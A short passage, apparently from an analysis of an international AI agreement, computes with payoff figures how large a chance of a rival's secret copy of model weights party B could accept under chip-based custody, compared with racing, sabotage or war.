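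With the other guesses unchanged, B can accept up to a 4.4 per cent chance of a secret copy. If B were too far behind to race, and its best alternative were sabotage at −5, it could accept up to 9.7 per cent. If its only alternative were war at −40, it would accept even the 40 per cent chance, since the resulting −33.5 is still better than −40.

B could improve its position most by insisting that custody start before training, so that guarded chips recorded where the weights went and B's engineers could read the training data. If this cut the higher guess for the chance of a secret copy from 40 to 4 per cent, custody would be worth 0.4 to B in that case, just enough for B to accept.
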